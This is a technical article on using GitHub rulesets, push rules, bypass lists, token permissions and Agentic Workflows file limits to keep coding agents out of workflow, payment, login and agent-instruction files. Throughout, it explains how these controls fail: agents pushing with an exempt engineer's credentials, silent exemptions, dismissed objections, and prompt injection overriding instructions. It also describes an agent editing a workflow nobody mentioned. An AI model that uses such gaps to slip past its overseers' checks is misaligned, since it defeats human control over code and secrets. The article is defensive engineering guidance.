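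It might also have stopped some merges at Bashi AI that relied on agent-submitted approvals, because Manji's account had both made the last push and submitted the approval. Those pushes were branch updates, though, and Manji hadn't tested whether GitHub counts a branch update as a push that needs approval.

#### Who can dismiss a review

By default, anyone with write access can dismiss a reviewer's objection, so an agent that works through a developer's account may be able to do so too. If the developer tells it to get a pull request merged, the agent could treat dismissing the security team's objection as one more step in the task.

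In July 2026 GitHub added a ruleset setting that can prevent this. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* describes how administrators can list the users, teams and apps that may dismiss reviews. The shop could list the leads of the payments and security teams and leave out every agent account.

The restriction doesn't cause repeat reviews, but a pull request may have to wait if the objecting reviewer and everyone on the list are away. It is available in rulesets for a single repository, so a company that requires reviewers across its organization has to set up the list separately in each repository.

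These rules don't help when a reviewer writes an objection inside an approval. An engineer at Bashi AI approved two agent-built pull requests on the written condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both pull requests merged without the fix.

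## Blocking pushes to a path, and who is exempt

A required approval only blocks the merge. With the *Restrict file paths* push rule, GitHub rejects any commit that changes a listed path, so no one can open a pull request with it. This matters most for workflow files, which can run before a merge. GitHub warns administrators that if they let workflows run on Copilot's pushes without approval, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach its stored secrets.

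### Where the rule is available

Push rules work in private repositories and in *internal* ones, which all members of a company's enterprise account can read. When push rules became generally available, GitHub offered them for private repositories on its Team plan, and for internal repositories and whole organizations on Enterprise Cloud. The shop has one private repository, so the Team plan is enough. Public repositories can't use push rules on any plan, so an open-source project has to rely on required approvals and on the permissions of the agent's credentials.

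The rule also covers every fork of the repository, so an agent that can't push a workflow change to the shop's repository can't push it to a fork either. A developer who creates a fork can't exempt anyone there, because GitHub lets only accounts exempt in the original repository bypass the rule in its forks.

One rule can list up to 200 paths of up to 200 characters each. That is plenty for directories, but a script that lists every sensitive file by name could soon reach the limit.

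### Patterns and exceptions

The paths use fnmatch patterns, in which an asterisk doesn't match a slash. According to GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository*, a pattern needs two asterisks to match files in subdirectories. To block changes to all the payment code, the shop would need `payments/**/*`, not `payments/*`. GitHub doesn't support brace shorthand such as `deploy.{yml,yaml}`, so a team that wants to block both files has to list each name.

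Published examples need checking against these details. An example in Pulumi's *RepositoryRuleset* (2026), a manual page for a tool that manages such settings as code, blocks pushes to `.github/workflows/*` and `*.env`. The first pattern covers all workflows because GitHub Actions doesn't look for them in subdirectories. The second is meant for files that often hold passwords, but it would miss `config/prod.env` if the asterisk doesn't match slashes here either. The pattern `**/*.env` should match that file as well.

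Since August 2026, administrators have also been able to exempt paths from the rule, though this feature is still in public preview. GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* gives the example of blocking JAR files (packaged Java programs) everywhere except `**/gradle/wrapper/*.jar`, where the Gradle build tool keeps one. The shop could block all of `.github/` except `.github/ISSUE_TEMPLATE/**/*`, which holds the bug report forms. GitHub validates the patterns when an administrator saves them, but a valid pattern can still match the wrong files.

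A path exception applies to every account. To let only some accounts change a path, the shop needs the *bypass list*, which names the people, teams, roles and apps that may skip a ruleset's rules.

### A block on the shop's workflow files

ghsioux, in *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets*, published a short configuration that blocks changes to workflow files for everyone except the repository's administrators. The shop's version exempts the platform team instead, with 103 standing for that team:

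```
{
  "name": "workflow-files",
  "target": "push",
  "enforcement": "active",
  "rules": [
    { "type": "file_path_restriction",
      "parameters": {
        "restricted_file_paths": [".github/workflows/**/*"] } }
  ],
  "bypass_actors": [
    { "actor_id": 103,
      "actor_type": "Team",
      "bypass_mode": "always" }
  ]
}
```

The target `push` makes this a push ruleset. The configuration names no branch, because the rule covers all of them.

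A path restriction also has no field for the accounts to block. It applies to everyone who isn't on the bypass list, so the shop can't write a rule that stops only agents. Instead, the shop has to block everyone and then exempt the people who may edit the files.

### Which accounts the rule binds

Suppose the agent that replaces the logging call has its own bot account, which isn't on the bypass list. If the agent pushes all four edits in one commit, GitHub rejects the push because the commit changes `deploy.yml`. This happens even if a platform engineer asked for the change, because GitHub checks the bot's account for an exemption.

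Suppose the same engineer runs a command-line agent that pushes with the engineer's credentials. GitHub accepts the commit because the engineer's team is on the bypass list. The workflow edit is now in the repository, where GitHub Actions can run it even if nobody has read it.

| Who edits `deploy.yml` | Account GitHub checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with its own account | The bot | Rejected |
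| A payments developer, by hand | The developer | Rejected |
| An agent using that developer's credentials | The developer | Rejected |
| A platform engineer, by hand | The engineer | Accepted |
| An agent using that engineer's credentials | The engineer | Accepted |

The second premise behind path rules was that they bind the account the agent uses. Here, that is true for the bot and most developers' agents, but not for the platform team's agents. This is a problem because the platform team maintains the workflows and is also the most likely to ask an agent to edit them.

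To avoid blocking its other developers, the shop could exempt a team that contains every human employee. Bots would still be blocked, but any agent on any developer's laptop could then change the workflows. A short exemption list blocks more agents but also more people. Exempting a role, such as write, would also exempt the bot if it is an ordinary user account with that role.

With ghsioux's configuration, any agent running under an administrator's account could edit the workflows. That would have included Bashi AI's agents, which worked through Manji's account.

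In May 2026 GitHub began allowing exemptions for individual users in rulesets for a single repository. Previously a company that wanted to exempt one person had to create a team or role. The shop could now exempt the two engineers who maintain the workflows without exempting the rest of the platform team. But GitHub also mentions service accounts as a use for the feature, and an administrator who wants to stop an agent's pushes from being rejected can exempt its account just as easily.

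#### Keeping the exempt credentials away from the agent

The surest remedy is to give agents their own accounts and keep those accounts off the exempt list. If an exempt engineer also runs an agent locally, the agent must not be able to use the engineer's credentials. Dev Leader's *The GitHub Copilot CLI Permission Model* (2026) advises developers not to give the tool access to their home directory, or to a parent folder that contains credentials and unrelated repositories. An agent confined to the shop's project folder is less likely to find a password or key with more access, although the program it uses to push may still fetch the engineer's credentials automatically.

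A team can check what an agent's credentials allow. According to GitHub's *Repository rules public beta updates* (2023), when a program requests a ruleset's details, the response includes a field, `current_user_can_bypass`, that shows whether the user making the request can bypass the ruleset. The team should send the request with the agent's credentials, because a request from an administrator's account would return the administrator's access instead. A more direct test is to have the agent add a harmless comment to a workflow on a spare branch.

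### Always, pull requests only, and exempt

An account on a bypass list can have one of three kinds of permission. One of them, *Always allow*, lets the account push or merge despite the rules. GitHub describes this standard bypass as a "break glass" action that someone has to take explicitly and that shows up prominently in the audit records.

With *For pull requests only*, the account can't push directly and has to open a pull request, which it can then merge despite the rules. The pull request leaves a record that colleagues can read, so this setting suits a platform lead who occasionally needs to override the approval rules on the main branch. An agent with the lead's credentials couldn't push directly to main, but it might still open a pull request and use the bypass to merge it. GitHub's instructions offer this choice for branch rulesets but not for push rulesets, where it would make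 little sense because a push rule applies before a pull request exists.

GitHub added the third kind, *Exempt*, in September 2025. It silently skips the rules for an exempt account. GitHub recommends it for trusted automation that makes many changes, such as a program that moves repositories between systems, where a bypass record for every change would be a nuisance.

Choosing *Exempt* for a coding agent would be a mistake where a rule protects workflow files, even though the agent also makes many changes. A migration program does the same job each time, but an agent decides during the task which files to edit. The logging agent, for example, edited a workflow that the developer had never mentioned. If the agent's account had a standard bypass, the edit would at least leave a record.

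The same applies to people who run agents under their own names. GitHub's *Managing code rulesets for repositories in your enterprise* describes a "Rule insights" page, which lists the actions that passed, failed or bypassed the rules. With the standard bypass, an edit by the platform engineer's agent would appear there under the engineer's name, and the engineer could say whether they knew about it. With a silent exemption, the page would probably have no entry to ask the engineer about.

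In its advice on governing agents, GitHub recommends watching the audit log for ruleset bypasses by agents, using the `actor_is_agent` field. This should find a bypass by Copilot, but it is unlikely to find one by an agent using a developer's credentials, because GitHub can't reliably distinguish the agent from the developer. For the workflow files, it would be better to review every bypass, whoever made it.

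### Why Copilot can be on a bypass list

In November 2025, GitHub let administrators add Copilot's agent to bypass lists so that it could work in repositories with rules it couldn't follow, a reason that had little to do with sensitive files. For example, some companies require *signed commits*, which carry a cryptographic signature that GitHub can verify, and Copilot couldn't sign its commits. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets*, GitHub automatically disabled the agent in any repository with such a rule.

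A company therefore had to choose between keeping the rule and using the agent. safnet's *Copilot Commit Signing* (2025) describes a developer who, that June, had to turn off the signing requirement before accepting Copilot's pull request and found no way to exempt Copilot alone. The bypass option made that exemption possible, so a company could keep the requirement for its human developers.

The same post shows why a company might want signatures. The developer copied the author details from one of Copilot's commits into a new commit, and the only visible difference was the missing "Verified" badge. Anyone can write any name into a commit, so searching for commits by Copilot is an unreliable way to find an agent's workflow edits.

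Copilot began signing every commit in April 2026. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, it now works in repositories that require signatures. A company that exempted Copilot only because of the signature requirement should remove the exemption. Leaving it in place causes no errors, so nothing will remind the company to remove it.

GitHub acknowledges in its current advice to companies that Copilot may still have trouble with other rules about commits. A rule might require an author's email address at the company's domain, or an issue number in every commit message. An exemption from such a rule does little harm if it covers nothing else. In its advice on governing agents, GitHub says to avoid exempting their changes from existing checks or rulesets. This is sound advice for rules that protect files.

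A path restriction probably won't disable Copilot, since the agent can comply by not changing the restricted files. But GitHub's announcement doesn't mention path restrictions, so the shop should try the rule in a test repository first.

### Why path rules need their own ruleset

An account on a ruleset's bypass list can skip every rule in that ruleset. Suppose the shop has a single ruleset for its main branch, which requires company email addresses in commits, approval from code owners, and three approvals for `payments/charge.ts` under the required reviewer rule. An agent's bot account doesn't have a company email address, so an administrator adds it to the bypass list. The bot is now exempt from the approvals as well. Copilot still couldn't merge its own work, but another agent whose account can merge could merge a change to `payments/charge.ts` without any review.

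The shop can avoid this by putting the email requirement in one ruleset and the approvals in another, and exempting the bot only from the first. GitHub enforces every ruleset that applies to a branch, and where two set different versions of the same rule, it enforces the stricter one. A repository can have up to 75 rulesets, so there is room to split rules this way.

Path restrictions belong to push rulesets, while rules about signatures and email addresses belong to branch rulesets. But push rulesets can also limit file size and type, and Pulumi's example puts these limits in the same ruleset as the path restrictions. If the shop copied it and then exempted a bot that uploads product videos from the 100 MB size limit, the bot could also rewrite the deployment workflow, because the exemption would apply to the whole ruleset. If the workflow restriction had its own ruleset, it would still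 apply to the bot.

The shop may not need to exempt any account from the size limit. Path exceptions also work for that rule, so an administrator can allow large files in `media/` and keep the bot off the bypass list.

Copying a ruleset to another repository can also introduce mistakes. Administrators can export the settings to a file and import them elsewhere, but the file leaves out the bypass list. Someone then has to rebuild the list, probably while developers wait for their workflow edits to go through. Exempting all administrators is the quickest way to stop the complaints, but it also exempts their agents.

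### A separate permission for workflow files

GitHub has another control that applies only to workflow files. Programs usually log in to GitHub with a *token*, a string of characters that carries a set of permissions. A token that can write to a repository's other files can't change those in `.github/workflows/` unless it also has a permission called `workflow` or `workflows`, depending on the kind of token.

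In *Workflows vs actions*, a 2021 thread on GitHub's forum, a user wanted one workflow to update the others every few days. GitHub blocked the update because an app needs the `workflows` permission to create or update a workflow. The user then tried to grant that permission to the token that GitHub Actions creates for each run, but GitHub rejected the workflow file as invalid. An agent with only that token could not have edited the workflows, whatever its instructions.

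A program without the workflow permission could once create a release, a published version of the software, from a commit that changed a workflow but wasn't yet on any branch or tag. Since November 2023, GitHub has required the permission for this too (GitHub, 2023).

The workflow permission belongs to the token rather than the account, so it can restrict an exempt engineer's agent without restricting the engineer. Suppose the agent works through a GitHub App (an integration with its own permissions) that lacks the workflow permission. When an app acts on a user's behalf, GitHub allows only what both the user and the app may do. The engineer could still edit `deploy.yml` by hand, but the agent couldn't, although both act under the same name.

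An app can also act under its own identity, and then only its own permissions count. If the app has the workflow permission, a junior developer could ask it for a workflow change that the developer's own token wouldn't allow. The push rule would still stop the change unless an administrator had put the app on the bypass list. The workflow permission and the push rule can each block changes that the other allows, so it makes sense to use both.

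The token permission protects only workflow files, not paths such as `/payments/` or `/auth/`, and it works only if the agent can't find another credential on the same machine. It also doesn't appear to stop Copilot, since GitHub tells reviewers to look out for workflow changes in Copilot's pull requests. Still, it may be the only control that works before the merge in a public repository, where push rules aren't available.

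### Blocking compared with review

GitHub rejects every change to a listed path from an account that isn't exempt, so a block doesn't depend on anyone's attention. A busy reviewer, by contrast, can approve a workflow change without noticing that it prints a password. If the agent's account is properly separate, a block is about as certain as a path rule can be.

The drawback is that GitHub checks only the path of a change. The logging agent's edit to `deploy.yml` was legitimate, but GitHub still rejects it, along with the three other edits. Reversing the workflow edit in a second commit may not be enough, because the earlier commit still contains it. GitHub says a contributor has to remove the restricted content from the commits.

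An agent on a developer's laptop can usually do that, since its files are still there. An agent in the cloud may lose its work if the session ends before it recovers from the rejection. GitHub recommends running Copilot on a temporary machine that disappears at the end of each session. Telling the agent about the rule in advance doesn't guarantee that it will comply, but can keep it from preparing a commit that GitHub will reject. GitHub's sample instructions for agents, for example, include a line against editing workflow files without explicit approval. Some agent systems also check the list of changed files before they push.

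Somebody still has to change the workflow. For the logging task, a platform engineer could first merge a change that makes the workflow's search of the test output accept both the old and new log formats. The agent could then change the other three files without breaking the tests. This is safe and takes a few minutes, but only if the engineer knows about the problem before the agent starts.

#### When the blocked change is routine

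Blocking a path causes more problems when an agent is supposed to change the protected files regularly. In *GitHub OAuth scope issue preventing writes to workflow files in Zapier integration*, a user on the automation company Zapier's forum describes having Claude make small fixes in a repository, including updating the versions of ready-made actions in the workflows so that the team's security scans stayed current. Claude could write to every file except those in `.github/workflows/`. Attempts to write there failed with only a "404 Not Found", and the team had to work out by elimination that the file's location was the cause.

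The token permission probably stopped Claude, rather than a push rule, but the effect was the same. A person had to edit the files by hand, or the security scans fell behind. For this job, the shop could put Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, on the bypass list instead of its coding agent. That exemption would be narrower, because Dependabot has a much more limited job than an agent that takes requests in ordinary language.

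#### Asking for an exception

GitHub acknowledges that push rules can slow development, and its *Push rule delegated bypass and custom property regex support are generally available* (2025) presents a partial remedy called *delegated bypass*. When GitHub rejects a push, the contributor can ask for an exception. Members of the bypass list get an email with a link to the request and have seven days to approve or deny it. If they approve, the contributor can push the commit. If nobody answers in time, the request expires.

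For the logging change, a platform engineer would look at the edit to `deploy.yml` and allow the push if it was harmless. Unlike a required approval on the pull request, this review happens before GitHub Actions can run the new workflow. But as with any review, the engineer may approve the request without reading the change. If an agent works with that engineer's credentials, it may be able to approve the request itself.

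The exception covers only the push. The pull request still needs whatever approvals the main branch requires, so the platform team may have to review the same line twice. That is reasonable for a workflow that can reach the shop's passwords, but it would be tiresome for files that change every day.

Before enforcing a block, administrators on a GitHub enterprise account can run the ruleset in "Evaluate" mode, which records which pushes would have failed but doesn't reject them. A few weeks of records would show how often the block would stop legitimate changes.

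ghsioux suggests using the same kind of rule for `package.json`, the file that lists the outside libraries a JavaScript project uses. There are good reasons to watch that file, but in the shop a block would reject every agent task that adds or updates a library, and developers would soon ask for exemptions. Required approval is a better fit, because a new library in the main project usually does its damage after the merge. A workflow file changes less often and can do harm as soon as someone pushes it, so there the lost work and the occasional manual edit are worth accepting.

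## File limits applied before an agent's pull request is opened

A push rule can't single out agents, because GitHub checks only which account pushes. A team can avoid this problem by blocking the agent from pushing and having it pass its changes to a separate program that checks which files they modify before opening a pull request. GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents inside GitHub Actions, works this way.

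### How the agent hands over its changes

A team describes the task in ordinary language in a Markdown file that begins with a block of settings. When the workflow runs, the agent gets its own copy of the repository and a read-only GitHub token. It can edit files and commit changes in that copy, but it can't push those commits.

GitHub's *Under the hood* says the designers assumed an agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't. One reason is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or bug report. The agent therefore only drafts its changes, and other programs check them after it exits.

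The shop's logging task would go through these steps:

1. The agent edits the four files, commits them in its copy and records a request for a pull request.
2. The agent's job ends, and GitHub Actions stores the commits (the *patch*) with the request.
3. A detection job scans both for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code.
4. Another job, which has write permission, compares the changed files with the team's limits.
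5. If the limits allow it, that job puts the patch on a new branch, pushes the branch and opens the pull request.

This arrangement's effectiveness depends on how well the jobs are separated. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires the agent's job to have no write permission and keeps the write credentials in the later jobs. An agent that ignores its instructions can still put a forbidden edit in the patch, but it can't push the edit itself.

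### What GitHub protects by default

The file check began in March 2026 with *dependency manifests*, which list the outside libraries a project uses. GitHub renamed the setting to `protected-files` as the check grew to cover other kinds of file.

| Protected by default | Why an agent's edit is risky |
|---|---|
| Dependency manifests and their lockfiles, such as `package.json`, `go.mod` and `requirements.txt` | A new entry brings in someone else's code |
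| `CODEOWNERS` | It decides who reviews later changes |
| Agent instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` | Later agents follow them |
| `.github/` | It holds the workflows, which may have access to secrets |
| Other top-level directories whose names start with a dot, such as `.husky/` and `.vscode/` | They hold scripts and settings for developers' tools |
| Common documents, such as `README.md` and `SECURITY.md` | Agents often read them for background |

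GitHub's general reason for these limits is the risk of supply chain attacks, in which an attacker gets harmful code into a project through its libraries or build system. An agent could help such an attack by accident or because of prompt injection. Many edits to the restricted files would also continue to have effects after the task ends. For example, a bad line in `AGENTS.md` could mislead every agent that later works in the repository.

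The rule for dot-directories also covers directories that don't exist yet. If the shop adopts a new development tool that keeps its settings in a top-level dot-directory, nobody has to update the list.

However, the list contains nothing specific to the shop, such as `/payments/` or `/auth/`, so only one of the four edits in the logging patch, to `.github/workflows/deploy.yml`, touches a protected file. A team can remove files from the list with the `exclude` setting, but GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference* shows no setting for adding files.

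### Four policies and a changed default

The team's policy determines what the job does when a patch touches a protected file. The table applies to a job that is allowed to push workflow files.

| Policy | What happens to the logging patch |
|---|---|
| `blocked` | The job reports an error and opens no pull request |
| `fallback-to-issue` | The job pushes the branch but opens an issue for a person to review, instead of a pull request |
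| `request-review` | The job opens the pull request with a warning at the top and tries to submit a review that requests changes |
| `allowed` | The job opens an ordinary pull request |

The default has been `request-review` since 22 May 2026, when a maintainer merged GitHub's *Add request_review protected-files mode for create_pull_request* (2026). Some of GitHub's pages still give the old default, `blocked`, including the *Glossary*, which leaves out `request-review`. A team that still wants refusals now has to set `protected-files: blocked` itself. The May change concerned new pull requests, so a team whose agents also push to existing ones should set the policy for those pushes explicitly.

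The logging patch probably wouldn't become a pull request under any of the four policies unless the shop also set up a GitHub App and turned on `allow-workflows`. The job normally uses the GitHub Actions token, which can't push workflow files, so the push would fail and, by default, the job would put the patch in an issue instead.

#### What the new default gains

The maintainer asked for the new default in a one-line comment that gave no reason, but the old default had an obvious drawback. If an agent replaces the shop's logging library instead of one function, it has to edit `package.json`, and under `blocked` that one-line change stops the whole patch, including any useful work in the other files.

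With `request-review`, reviewers see the complete change in the pull request, along with a warning that names the protected files. This is clearly better than blocking routine work such as library updates, which would mostly lead the team to turn the check off. The error report for a blocked patch includes the lines a team can paste into its settings to get an issue instead.

#### What it loses

With `blocked`, the change can't go any further through this route. With `request-review`, somebody has to read the warning and act on it, and the change may be merged before they do. DagsHub's *request changes tips*, copied from GitHub's manual, explains that a review requesting changes blocks the merge if the repository requires reviews and the reviewer has write access. In a repository that doesn't require reviews, the request is only informational and doesn't block the merge.

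The job may be unable to submit the objection, because GitHub doesn't let an author formally request changes to their own pull request, and the account that opens the pull request may also be the one that reviews it. In that case, the job posts an ordinary comment, which doesn't block the pull request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that even a successful blocking review doesn't prove that the repository's rules require a person's approval.

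The pull request that introduced the policy shows that a comment may not stop a merge. Copilot wrote the code, and an automated check commented that the change had skipped the project's required planning discussion. The maintainer merged it the same day. The check may well have been wrong, since the maintainer was directing Copilot's work, but the change could be merged without anyone responding to the comment.

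If the objection blocks the merge, a person will usually have to dismiss it, because the bot won't review the change again and approve it. People can get into the habit of dismissing these objections. GitHub also has a setting that lets an agent dismiss reviews from its own workflow's account. A team that relies on these warnings should leave it off.

Withholding auto-merge is a firmer safeguard. If a team has configured auto-merge for the agent's pull requests, the job does not enable it whenever `request-review` applies, even if the job can't submit its objection. A person can still merge the pull request by hand if the repository's rules allow it.

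Code in a flagged pull request may also run before anyone reviews it. Pull requests from GitHub Agentic Workflows don't start the repository's tests by default, but a team can supply a token that makes the tests run. A test run could then install a malicious library that the agent added to `package.json`. The `blocked` setting prevents this by stopping the edit from reaching a branch.

The specification's principle that "Proceeding with degraded security is worse than failing" supports refusal. Refusal would be too strict for library updates, but it suits the shop's logging agent, which has no reason to edit workflows or `CODEOWNERS`. The shop could choose `blocked` for that agent and `request-review` for an agent that updates libraries, provided the shop's main branch requires approval for changes to `package.json`.

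### Forbidden lists and allowed lists

The protected-files setting is a forbidden list, so the job lets through anything that isn't on it. A team can also set `allowed-files`, which does the opposite and refuses a patch if any file in it isn't listed. For example, the shop could restrict an agent to shared helper functions:

```
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    protected-files: blocked
    allowed-files:
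      - lib/**
```

The two lists treat the logging patch very differently:

| Changed file | Default protected list | Allowed list with only `lib/**` |
|---|---|---|
| `lib/log.ts` | Passes | Passes |
| `payments/charge.ts` | Passes | Refused |
| `auth/session.ts` | Passes | Refused |
| `.github/workflows/deploy.yml` | Caught | Refused |

The allowed list keeps the agent out of the card and login code, which the protected list doesn't cover. If the shop created a `/billing/` directory next year, the allowed list would keep the agent out of that too, without anyone updating it. But both lists let the agent change `lib/log.ts`, and a change there could start writing card numbers to the logs.

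One unlisted file is enough for a refusal, so the shop would get no pull request for the logging task. Adding `payments/**` and `auth/**` to the list wouldn't help, because the workflow edit would still be outside it. The developer who asked for the change didn't know it would involve a workflow, so nobody could have written the right list in advance. The developer does at least learn from the refusal that the task affects more of the repository than expected.

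Allowed lists work better for narrow, repeated jobs. An agent that corrects documentation only needs to change files in `docs/**`, so if its patch changes anything else, something has probably gone wrong. A forbidden list is more practical for open-ended tasks, but the team has to protect its own sensitive directories another way.

#### Easy mistakes with the lists

The job checks `allowed-files` and the protected-files policy separately, so a workflow file on the allowed list must still pass the protected-files policy. The allowed list also blocks any file it doesn't include. If a team adds only `.github/workflows/*` because it wants an agent to be able to edit workflows as well, the agent can no longer change anything else.

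In a CODEOWNERS file, `*.ts` matches TypeScript files in every directory, but in `allowed-files` the same pattern matches only those at the root. The shop would need `**/*.ts` to include `payments/charge.ts`.

Two other settings, `exclude` and `excluded-files`, are easy to confuse. `exclude` removes a file's protection, so the agent can change it without triggering the policy. `excluded-files` removes a file's changes from the patch and skips both checks for that file. If the shop put `.github/workflows/**` in `excluded-files`, the other three logging edits could go ahead, but the workflow would still search for log lines in the old format. The reviewers might not realize that the agent had already written the missing edit.

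### A limit on the size of the patch

By default, the job also rejects a patch that changes more than 100 files or is larger than 4,096 KB. The logging patch changes four files and passes. If the same request in a large company produced a patch of 250 files, the job would reject it, report the number of files, and name the setting to change, `max-patch-files`, which can be raised to 300 with one line.

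This limit helps prevent accidents, such as an agent reformatting the whole repository or committing a folder of downloaded libraries. It doesn't account for how dangerous changes to particular files are, and a single line in `payments/charge.ts` can do more harm than 99 new translations. The limit also applies to each pull request separately. A run can open only one by default, but if a team allows three, the agent could change up to 300 files without exceeding the limit.

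### Permissions on a laptop and instructions in a prompt

Agents that run on a developer's machine have their own path controls. Copilot CLI has permission prompts, and Claude Code has a settings file where a developer can deny edits to chosen paths. The agent program, not the language model, enforces these permissions, so they can stop an edit even if the model ignores its instructions.

Permission settings in the agent's program are weaker protection than a separate job with its own credentials. If a permission covers only the program's editing tool, the agent may be able to change the same file with a shell command. The developer can also approve everything in advance. And since each developer can have different settings, a file blocked on one laptop may not be blocked on another.

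An instruction such as "do not edit workflow files" works only if the model follows it. Prompt injection can defeat it by getting the model to follow other instructions.

A review step can have the same weakness if the agent can skip it. One GitHub feature lets agents suggest changes to issues for a person to approve. GitHub (2026) calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can apply the changes directly.

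| Control | What enforces it | Does it hold if the agent ignores its instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a prompt | The model | No |
| Path permission in a local tool | The agent program on the developer's machine | Partly, for the actions the program checks |
| `protected-files: blocked`, `allowed-files` and size limits | A separate job in GitHub Actions | Yes, for patches sent through that job |
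| Required approval or push rule | GitHub's servers | Yes, unless the account is exempt |

### Why the repository still needs its own rules

Unlike platform rules, the job's limits can differ for each agent, so the shop can let one edit only `docs/` and another only `lib/` without restricting its human developers. The limits can also stop a change before it's pushed to a public repository, where push rules aren't available.

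However, the job checks only the patches it receives. Any agent with write access, such as a command-line agent on a developer's laptop, can push without going through it. Even within GitHub Agentic Workflows, a team can give an agent direct write permission or add custom jobs, which GitHub describes as separate trust boundaries.

The pull request can also change after the job has opened it. A developer could later push an edit to `payments/charge.ts` onto the agent's branch, and the job wouldn't check it. A required approval on the main branch would still apply, because GitHub checks the pull request's files when someone tries to merge it.

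The limits are set in a file in the repository's `.github/` directory. The default list covers that directory, which makes it harder for an agent to loosen the limits, but a person with write access can propose the same edit and perhaps merge it without review. The shop therefore needs a platform rule that requires the platform team to approve changes to `.github/`.

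## Which files to protect, and what path patterns miss

Path rules depend on a team knowing where serious damage would start. A path is a reliable sign of danger if edits there are often dangerous and edits elsewhere can't easily cause the same damage. The shop's deployment workflow comes close to meeting both conditions, because GitHub Actions looks for workflows only in `.github/workflows/`. Card numbers are harder to protect with path rules because the payment code passes them to functions in other directories.

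### Reasons for protecting a file

#### Workflows run with secrets

Workflow files are the strongest candidates for protection, since they can run with secrets before anyone merges them. Some now also start coding agents. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) searched about 196,000 active GitHub repositories and found 6,345 whose workflows had started or configured a coding agent, mostly to review pull requests or sort incoming issues. These workflows often have ordinary file names, so a team can't easily write a pattern that matches only them and has to cover the whole directory instead.

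A one-line edit to such a file can remove a safe workflow's limit on who can start it. The trigger `pull_request_target` can expose a repository's secrets to a workflow started from a fork. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that only 55% of the 327 agent workflows using this trigger limited who could start them. In the others, an outsider's pull request may be enough to start the agent.

A rule for workflow files wouldn't interrupt agents very often. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) examined 8,031 pull requests in which agents had changed files in YAML, the format used for GitHub's workflows and many other settings. Of the 711,923 file changes in the data, 3.25% were to YAML files. Only a third of those configured continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of code, so CI files made up about 1.1% of all changes. The share of pull requests that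 changed a CI file was higher, at 2,383 of a wider set of 33,580, or about one in 14.

Maintainers merged 67.77% of the pull requests with CI changes and 71.80% of the others. The gap was larger for some agents. Maintainers merged Copilot's pull requests more often when those changed CI files (58.67% against 40.92%), but merged OpenAI Codex's less often (77.01% against 82.89%). Workflow runs succeeded about equally often with and without CI changes (75.59% and 74.87%).

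Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other code. They may work as reliably, but a successful run shows only that the workflow finished without an error, and a workflow that prints a password in its log can do that too. The figures are therefore a poor reason to leave workflow files unprotected.

Protecting the workflow directory doesn't protect scripts stored elsewhere, even if a workflow runs them. If `deploy.yml` runs `scripts/deploy.sh`, an agent can change the deployment by editing that script. The script runs with whatever secrets the workflow gives it, so it needs the same protection.

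#### Instructions and settings steer later agents

An edit to `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` looks like a documentation change, but later agents may act on it. Suppose an agent writes in one of these files that the login tests are unreliable and can be skipped. Agents could then do less testing on every later change to the login code, and nothing in those pull requests would show that the earlier edit was the cause.

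Settings files can do harm more directly. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes flaws in Claude Code, since fixed, that the security firm Check Point disclosed in February 2026. Settings in a malicious repository could make the agent run commands at startup, before the user had said whether to trust the repository. Other settings determine which outside tools an agent can use, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. GitHub's advice to require owner approval for Copilot's settings also covers MCP configuration files.

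These files have recognizable names but can be in several directories. In a CODEOWNERS file, the pattern `AGENTS.md` without a slash covers copies in every directory. A team that adopts another agent should check which files that agent reads and add them.

#### Dependency manifests bring in other people's code

One new line in `package.json` can add thousands of lines of code that nobody on the team wrote. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) studied 117,062 changes to such files in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*. When agents added or updated a library, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version was already available for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices.

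The agents' mistakes were also harder to fix. The nearest fix was in a new major version for 36.8% of the agents' vulnerable choices, compared with 12.9% of people's. Moving to a new major version may require changes to the project's own code. Overall, agents introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. However, the study didn't match the tasks that agents and people worked on, and people may have done more of the updates meant to fix vulnerabilities.

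A path rule brings in a reviewer, but the reviewer can't tell from a version number whether the version is safe, while a program can look it up. *YUL* (2026) presents a system that checks each library an agent wants to use against the public registry and blocks outdated versions. When the agent started with an outdated version, it ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 runs with Anthropic's Opus and 52 of 54 with DeepSeek. The latest version isn't always safe, since an attacker may have just published it, so the shop would also need to check for known vulnerabilities and malicious packages.

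People are more useful for deciding whether the project needs a new library at all. That question rarely comes up. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests added a dependency. A pattern for `package.json` can't single out these pull requests because it also matches every version update and edit to the project's build commands.

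#### Logins and payments need specialists

A mistake in `/auth/` can let a stranger into a customer's account, and one in `/payments/` can charge the customer twice. Ordinary tests may not catch either. The main reason to protect these directories is to have changes reviewed by someone who knows, for example, that a failed charge may still go through at the bank a minute later. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, and respondents described taking more care when an agent's change touched security, billing or deployment.

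A path rule for `/auth/` would miss much of the security work that agents do. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched pull request titles and descriptions and checked the results by hand. They found 1,293 security-related pull requests, about 4% of the agents' total. In these, agents most often worked on tests, documentation, configuration and error handling, which can be almost anywhere in a project.

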